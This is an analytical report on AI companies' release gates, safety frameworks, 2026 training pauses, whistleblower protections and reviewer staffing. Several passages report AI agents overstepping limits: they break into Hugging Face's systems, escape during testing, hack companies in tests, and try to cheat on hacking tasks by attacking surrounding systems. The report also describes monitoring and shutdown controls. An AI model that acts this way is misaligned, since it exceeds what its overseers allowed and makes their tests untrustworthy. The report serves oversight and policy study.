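OpenAI set no minimum testing window in the framework. It explained that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert examinations to check that those tests were reliable. The framework does have a fast track, but only for urgent dangers. The release gate also covers only three dangers, and flattery isn't one of them, so the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably have passed. In the same revision, OpenAI removed AI persuasion from the framework's list of risks, to handle it through other policies.

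The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this clause with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

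A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But suppose OpenAI normally requires a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests, and the rival's stops only 50%. A filter that stops 60% would meet the condition of being more protective. The only obstacle to using it would then be OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk, which executives would have to make while a competitor was taking their customers.

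In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI must write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. For example, if it accepted a risk because only vetted customers had access, it would have to reassess that risk before a wider launch.

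OpenAI also promised to publish important changes to this newer framework, with reasons, within 30 days. That would be an improvement, because OpenAI removed a provision from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without mentioning it in the change log, according to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page that tracks the conduct of AI companies.

### The requirements of late 2026

OpenAI's rules in 2025 dealt mostly with releases. In 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the company has since tried to add gates for training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models.

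Ideally these documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases. A safety case requires the people who want to go ahead to show that the system is safe, whereas NASA asked Columbia's engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

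In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

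The 35 seconds start only once someone has given the order. Under rules it described in August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. If the work wasn't stopped automatically, an hour could pass before the 35 seconds began. Pausing when staff are uncertain is still the right default.

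OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could do some of what Schuett wants from internal auditors, if they can look at past launches as well as models. A company spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, but it is too early to say whether they will.

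### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the government

Google DeepMind tests its models for what it calls critical capability levels, and has set alert thresholds to warn that a model is getting close to one. Under its 2025 rules, once a model reaches an alert threshold, a company council reviews and approves a plan for dealing with the danger. The rules list three possible councils, joined by "and/or", so outsiders can't tell which of them decides about a particular model. Two of the three are inside Google DeepMind, which now also runs the Gemini app, so they may not be independent of the people launching the product. Pressure to launch quickly has affected Google's reviews before, when the company introduced a rapid review route in 2023.

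Google also wrote in 2025 that its use of these rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This statement is vaguer than OpenAI's clause about rivals, because it sets no conditions that outsiders could check.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve only when the case for release relies heavily on the danger of rivals' models. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement but no approval from above the chief executive. A company that wanted a stronger rule could require both the announcement and the higher-level approval.

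OpenAI and Anthropic therefore leave the decision to a chief executive who is also responsible for revenue. This is defensible because someone has to weigh a product's benefits against its risks, and a safety committee could gain a reputation for caution by rejecting everything. But a clear threshold and a written record matter more when the person deciding has a reason to approve a release.

The US government has recently begun to act as an outside decision-maker. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI agreed to these reviews in June 2026, under a voluntary order from President Trump. Later that month, the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time, Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Officials don't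 have to meet OpenAI's sales targets, but they were concerned about security. A voluntary review is also least dependable when the company doesn't want to wait.

### Launches on the public record

| Date | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | OpenAI published the system card weeks after release |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google published a short card three weeks after release and a detailed report in late June |
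| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Some testers reportedly had less than a week |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI published no technical safety report |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | xAI published a model card about six weeks after release |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Some staff reportedly asked for a delay and didn't get one |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | The US government asked for a staggered release |
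| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI paused some training and delayed the release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the launch planned for October |

OpenAI appears most often partly because journalists watch it most closely, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. Several 2025 entries come from *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source that relies on press reports for some of its claims.

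Companies rarely publish how long testers had with a model. In December 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 for what they called a limited period. They didn't give the number of days, but said more time could have widened their findings. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of the outside testing of GPT-4o, but not how long testers had with a near-final version. HackerOne, which organises outside testing, sells engagements of 15 or 30 days, but these don't show how long testers had with any particular model.

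A testing window that was once long enough may also become too short as safeguards improve. *Lab Behavior & Industry* mentions one test in which an expert found a way past a model's safeguards in 10 minutes, and another in which finding a new one that worked on almost any request took more than seven hours. If better safeguards make each remaining weakness take about 40 times longer to find, testers with the same window will report fewer of them. A product manager could take this as proof that the model is safe, when the testers have run out of time.

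The reported dispute over GPT-5.2 came during an unusually crowded few weeks. xAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models between 17 and 24 November 2025, and OpenAI followed on 11 December. According to the wiki, some OpenAI employees had asked for more time, but competition forced the faster schedule. The account includes no mention of skipped tests, but the last tests could have been rushed even though the model had been in development for a long time.

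### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and critics called the six-page card it published three weeks later meagre. Sixty British politicians then signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its international promises. Google replied that the release had been experimental, so its usual documentation requirements didn't apply. OpenAI defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report by saying it was "not a frontier model". In the same month, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its Preparedness Framework findings with each frontier model release.

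OpenAI's excuse is the better one, because repeating every biological weapons test on a model clearly less capable than one already on the market would waste the testers' time. Calling a model "experimental" is a weaker excuse, because a model can do as much harm during an experiment as after it. In both cases, the company that wanted to release the model also chose the label that exempted it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to settle doubtful cases, which at least takes that choice away from the product team.

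xAI has a poor record. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. It had also promised a finished safety framework by May of that year, after publishing a draft in February, but didn't produce it until the same day in August. As a result, people used Grok 4 for six weeks before they could read what the company had tested.

A long gap between a launch and the publication of its card suggests that the evidence was unfinished when people approved the launch, or that they didn't ask for it in writing. If they had a written report, most of the card already existed on release day, and editing out secrets shouldn't take six weeks, although a late card doesn't prove that the company skipped its tests.

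### Independent ratings

In August 2025 researchers scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, according to *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%, in the same year that GPT-4.1's report was missing and o3's testing was reportedly rushed. The scores were based on what companies disclosed about their behaviour, so a company with good written policies can score well even if its testers are short of time. For arrangements that let outsiders report problems, companies averaged 34% and half scored zero.

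SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 because the company had moved away from precisely defined thresholds. That put it in the same "weak" category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of powerful technology, gave no company better than a C+ in its 2025 index. It also warned that companies design their own tests for dangerous capabilities and decide what to disclose, so they have a reason to understate alarming results.

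All these ratings predate the pauses of 2026. They are more useful for finding missing rules than for predicting how a company will behave when following a rule is expensive.

### Pauses in 2026

The best-documented case of a company stopping work is OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

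The two reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face in July and Astra, a new model that took no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in hacking. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

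OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the release was by then some weeks late and that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities at first.

The threshold worked. OpenAI had defined Critical capability long before it tested Astra, and it acted within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule that capability out. But other parts of the gate weren't ready. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's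 published accounts also describe a partial halt, in which some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI therefore wrote the new safety standard and, 25 days after its first warning, decided that it had met the standard. The decision may have been correct. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test, and a model may behave differently outside it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September the company disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training again.

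Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for such a pause, saying its guardrails already prevented behaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests companies publish may not represent how they have actually used a model. If so, a company can pass its own release gate with accurate evidence about a version of the system that differs from the one it has used.

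### A launch in 14 days

Suppose a company plans to launch a coding agent at the end of day 14. The full safety test begins on day 1 and takes 10 days, which leaves four days to spare. At the end of day 9, a tester finds that the agent sometimes copies customers' passwords into a file that other people can read. Engineers need three days to fix the fault.

Under a weak gate, the company hasn't decided what counts as a blocking fault, and the head of the product decides whether to launch. The engineers finish the fix at the end of day 12, which leaves testers two days to check the new version. They repeat the passwords test, which the agent now passes, but don't have time to find out whether the fix has broken something else. The product launches on time. Everyone involved could truthfully say that the review found a serious fault and the company fixed it, but nobody has recorded that the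 new version had a fifth of the normal testing.

Under a strong gate, the company has agreed in advance that any password leak blocks a launch and that a changed agent must repeat the full test. The retest runs from day 13 to day 22, and the launch is eight days late. The product head can ask for an exception, but someone outside the product line has to sign it and explain why a shorter test is enough. That person might reasonably agree to a four-day retest if the fix affects only one small part of the agent, and the launch would then be two days late.

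If testing had begun eight days earlier, the tester would have found the fault at the end of day 1. The engineers would have finished on day 4, and a full retest would have ended on day 14. The company could have kept both the strong gate and its original launch date, provided that a near-final version was ready for the earlier start.

### Delay and paperwork

The strongest objection to strict gates is that delay can also do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Attackers who use other models don't have to wait. Strict gates are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and says that securing its research systems has caused great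 cost and delay.

Gates can also add paperwork without improving safety. Staff in the interview studies complained of forms that satisfied a rule but changed nothing. A tedious gate also gives product teams a reason to call their work experimental so they can bypass the gate.

One response is to scale the review to the risk. Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year and tests each for 10 days, for a total of 500 days. If it tested its five major releases for 40 days each and the other 45 for only two days each, the total would fall to 290 days, and each major release would get four times as much testing. OpenAI does something similar when it reuses safeguards it has already tested on an earlier model.

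Someone has to decide which releases are minor, and they may be wrong. OpenAI expected the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to be subtle. A company could guard against such mistakes by giving five of the 45 minor releases, chosen at random, the full 10 days of testing. This would add 40 days of testing and show how often the "minor" label was wrong.

The other reply is to start testing earlier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's outside testers, and this helped in the example. Early testing finds faults while they are still easy to fix and lets testers prepare their tools before the final version arrives. But it can't replace a test of the final version. If a company counted early testing towards the minimum window, a product team could use up all the required days on a version it never intended to sell.

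Neither reply does much to stop a release gate from becoming a paperwork exercise. To check whether one has, auditors could retest a few approved products without telling the reviewers which ones. If they found serious faults that the reviewers had missed, the company would know that its forms were no substitute for testing.

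## Speaking up, rewards and staffing

A release gate can only stop faults that someone reports. The person who notices a strange result has to feel able to mention it, and someone else needs the time and a reason to follow it up. Hospitals, airlines and factories have worked on these problems for decades. AI companies could copy several of their practices, although hardly anyone has tested them in AI development.

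### A survey about silence

In a survey reported by Mousicos (2026) in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in the company.

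The headline was about safety, but the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. An engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would therefore count the same as a tester who kept quiet about a dangerous result. "AI workers" is also a broad group, and few of them test the most powerful models before release.

The survey came from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm that gets technology companies into the news. Such firms often publish surveys because journalists like to write about surprising numbers. Many respondents also said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position, a finding that could help the firm sell its work on companies' public image.

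Three months earlier, Futurism's *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (2026) had revealed that the agency was emailing journalists under the names of publicists who didn't exist. One photograph still had the watermark of a website that generates fake faces. The founder, Nadya Movchan, said the agency had bought ready-made accounts, with names and pictures, as a temporary measure because of a recent problem with its email domain. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that journalists found similar pitches dating from 2025. Movchan promised to stop. Tech.eu's reporter had also received many legitimate pitches from the agency over the years.

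The agency had recently deceived journalists to get coverage for its clients, so its survey needs more checking than usual, although none of this shows that the agency made it up. If the agency had picked 400 people at random, the margin of error on the 82% would be about four percentage points. If it took whoever volunteered, the true figure could be far lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer. The survey is useful for identifying reasons people keep quiet, but not for estimating how many do.

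There is also good evidence that some AI workers speak up. In July 2026, 1,134 people in the industry signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that staff of several rival companies had signed. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, describes leading researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions. Some of the most sought-after researchers have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and can get favourable terms for their shares and considerable freedom to speak.

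Famous researchers have unusual bargaining power that junior testers lack, so they could speak freely at a company where junior staff say very little. Signing a letter about national policy with a thousand others is also safer than telling a manager that a launch should be delayed.

### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, became interested in this subject after comparing eight nursing units in two hospitals in the 1990s. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest mistakes with drugs, but recorded error rates, which differed about tenfold between units, were higher in the units with better leadership. An observer who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and found that staff talked most openly about mistakes in the units with the highest rates. Edmondson concluded that the better teams probably reported more of their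 errors rather than making more, though eight units were too few to prove it.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. She measured it by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and teams that did so got better performance ratings from managers and customers. *Psychological Safety* (2017), by Frazier and colleagues, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was similarly linked to learning and sharing information.

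Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. A successful team may feel relaxed because it is successful, and people who like their team may give it high marks on every question. The studies are good evidence that openness and learning go together, but weaker evidence that training in openness would make an AI model safer.

Managers can still take simple steps to encourage people to speak up, such as asking for bad news at the start of a launch meeting, thanking the person who brings it, and reporting back on what happened next. If this works, the number of reported problems will probably rise. An executive who sees reports double from 20 to 40 a quarter might think the team has become careless. The company could test this by checking whether users are finding fewer serious faults after launch.

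A kind manager can't remove every reason employees stay silent. Psychological safety, which is about how teammates treat each other, doesn't cover the two fears in Movchan's survey, being blacklisted by the rest of the industry and losing shares under the company's contracts.

### Internal reporting channels

A reporting channel lets employees take a concern to someone other than their own manager. A good one allows anonymous reports, gives the investigator access to test results, sets a deadline for a reply, and sends serious cases to the board. For a concern about a launch, the deadline has to be short enough that the reply comes before the model ships.

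The best evidence on speaking up comes from outside AI. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million internal reports at American public companies. Companies whose staff used their reporting systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. Well-run companies may get more reports, so the systems may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding is evidence against treating few reports as a sign of a healthy company.

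Ali and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what happens in practice. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it faithfully without achieving its purpose. A hotline that logs every concern but never changes a launch would be an example of the second kind, which is harder to spot because the records show that staff followed the policy. Ali and colleagues also mention a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

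Anonymity also protects employees less when few people could have made the complaint. If only four people have tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, their manager can probably guess which of them complained. An outside body that collects reports from several companies would protect employees better, but it would know less about the models and might have to wait for a company to provide documents.

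### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

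Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

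A threat to take people's savings can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out, which weakens Altman's point that it never did. Nobody knows how many former employees kept quiet because of the threat, or whether any of them knew about a dangerous product. The agreements applied to departing employees, so they don't directly explain silence in meetings, but an employee who hears that critics can lose their shares may become cautious long before resigning.

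In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so. That year, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to abandon such agreements, set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and let employees go public if those channels failed. The last request is the most difficult for companies, because an employee who is wrong about a danger could reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

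### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a person inside the company who can investigate. The law also forbids contracts, including exit agreements, that prevent them from reporting.

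An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk generally means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The second ground may be more useful in practice, because the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A tester who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report it without proving that the model is dangerous. However, this requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

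Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell their directors about reports at least once a quarter. The requirements are sensible, but monthly updates are too slow for most launch decisions.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify, and outside contractors, who do much of the red-teaming, don't. Flattery and most other everyday chatbot harms fall well below the threshold for catastrophe. Other California laws protect workers who report illegal acts, but releasing a flawed product often isn't illegal.

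Research on fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers has limited effects on its own. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that were revealed by someone other than management. In most cases where the employee was publicly named, they reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers. SB 53 offers no such reward, and it would be hard to design one for helping to prevent a disaster.

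From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports. The summary will show whether anyone uses the law, but few reports could mean that companies are safe, that their internal channels work, or that people are still afraid to report.

### Rewarding review work

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, people paid for launches neglect review, so companies could count review work in promotions. Deng and colleagues found that some companies already count good documentation towards performance targets. But rewarding the number of reviews will lead to many quick ones, and rewarding the number of faults found will lead to a lot of trivial ones. A company would do better to have experienced reviewers read a random sample of each person's reviews, including those that found nothing, and judge whether the work was careful. This is slower and subject to the judges'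 biases.

Another proposal is to hold product leaders accountable for what their products do. Suppose a product head gets a $100,000 bonus for launching on time but loses it if the product causes a serious incident within a year. Just before launch, a tester finds a fault with a 5% chance of causing one. Launching on time still earns the product head $95,000 on average, while launching late earns nothing, so the penalty does little to discourage the launch. If the company paid the same bonus for a delay that reviewers requested, the product head would no longer lose money by waiting.

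Penalising incidents can also encourage people to hide them. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found little research on schemes that reward workplaces for low injury rates, but several experts thought such schemes could discourage workers from reporting injuries. A company could reduce this danger by penalising leaders who ignore or conceal a written warning, rather than everyone whose product has a fault.

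The same reasoning supports publishing reviews that don't blame the people involved in near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. Aviation has the best-known system. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations they report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and training have also improved, so no one can say how much the reports contributed.

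OpenAI published a useful review of the update that flattered users, but only after a failure that everyone could see. A near miss inside an AI company can stay secret, and lawyers may prefer secrecy because a frank account could help someone sue. Rivals and attackers could also learn from it. A company could share most of the lesson with other developers immediately and publish the technical details after fixing the fault. A no-blame policy shouldn't protect someone who knowingly hid a danger.

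### Enough reviewers, chips and rest

Speaking up achieves little if no one has time to investigate. The review queue described earlier grows very quickly when requests approach a team's capacity, so the number of reviewers should rise with the number of releases. A simple formula gives the size of the team:

reviewers = releases per year × reviewer-days per release / review days per reviewer per year

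Suppose a company makes 50 releases a year, each needing 30 days of a reviewer's time. If each reviewer spends 150 days a year on reviews and the rest on training, improving tools and leave, the company needs ten reviewers. If it plans 80 releases, it needs 16. If it keeps only ten, each release gets less than 19 days of review.

The best evidence for such a rule comes from nursing. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited how many patients each nurse could look after at some hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no limits. After two years, the odds that a patient would die within 30 days had fallen by 11% at the hospitals with limits and had not improved significantly at the others. The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, but a before-and-after comparison with a control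 group is stronger evidence than almost anything available on AI companies.

A staffing ratio can fail if a company meets it by using inexperienced people or giving product managers the title of reviewer. AI tools may also let one person check far more models, which would make an old ratio wasteful. The company should therefore recalculate how many days of review each release needs when its tools or models change.

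Safety tests also need computing power. To avoid the weakness of OpenAI's 20% promise, a company could reserve computing power for testing each model, for example 1% of the amount used to train it. Testers of larger models would then get more. The right percentage is unknown, and the reserve only works if product teams can't borrow it during a code red.

A company could give tired reviewers time to recover by ruling that nobody works on two launch pushes in a row and that everyone gets a fortnight of normal hours after each. If code reds are as routine as Altman says, managers could plan for them. No one has published a test of such a rule at an AI company, and Landrigan's two trials of doctors' hours had conflicting results. A larger trial by Bilimoria and colleagues (2016), covering 117 American surgical training programmes, relaxed the limits on shift length and rest but kept the cap of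 80 hours a week. Death or serious complications occurred in 9.1% of patients under the relaxed rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. Rest rules are unlikely to help much if the same amount of work falls on fewer people.

### What the EU asks for

The European Union has turned several of these ideas into official guidance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

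Under the Code, a company must describe in its safety framework who is responsible for managing severe risks. It should assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is being done. The company should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code sets no ratio or percentage, so a company can claim that almost any team is adequate.

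The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, its examples include leaders who set the right tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that people use and where reports get a proper response. The Code also lists anonymous staff surveys, which a regulator could compare from year to year. This would be much more informative than a single poll by a marketing agency.

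The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also warns that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost before a company realises that something serious has happened, so companies should keep records beforehand. Both points support recording near misses.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The underlying AI Act is binding, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could probably punish a missing safety framework much more easily than a culture in which people are afraid to speak,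 but it could ask for the survey results, the number of reviewers and what happened to each internal report.

The drafters considered whistleblower protection a gap in the law and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office opened one in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The drafters also worried about staffing at the AI Office, where staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines and nobody was assigned to watch for new developments. An understaffed regulator could develop the same kind of backlog as the companies it supervises. The drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

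### Which practices have the best evidence

The table ranks the practices from strongest to weakest evidence. The ranking is a judgement, and none of the evidence in the first six rows comes from safety review at an AI company.

| Practice | Best evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing that rises with workload | Before-and-after comparison with a control group | Hospitals |
| Limits on long shifts | Randomised trials with conflicting results | Hospitals |
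| Psychological safety | Many surveys, mostly correlational | Hospitals, factories and other workplaces |
| Internal reporting channels | Link between heavier use and fewer lawsuits | Public companies |
| Whistleblower laws | Comparison of fraud cases, which supports rewards more than protection | Health care and other industries |
| Blame-free reports of near misses | Decades of use without a control group | Aviation |
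| Promotion credit for review and answerable product leaders | Economic theory and interviews | Technology companies, with little testing |
| Reserved computing power and limits on consecutive launch pushes | No direct tests | Proposals for AI companies |

A practice low in the table can still be a good idea. Removing a threat to employees' shares, for example, costs a company almost nothing, so it needs much less evidence to justify it than doubling the number of reviewers does.

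AI companies could improve the evidence themselves. A company with 12 product teams could introduce a new reporting channel or staffing ratio in three of them each quarter, in random order, using the teams still waiting as a comparison. It would measure how many concerns people raised, how long each took to get an answer, and how many serious faults users found later. Twelve teams may be too few to detect a small effect, but controlled experiments of any size are very rare in research on responsible AI work.
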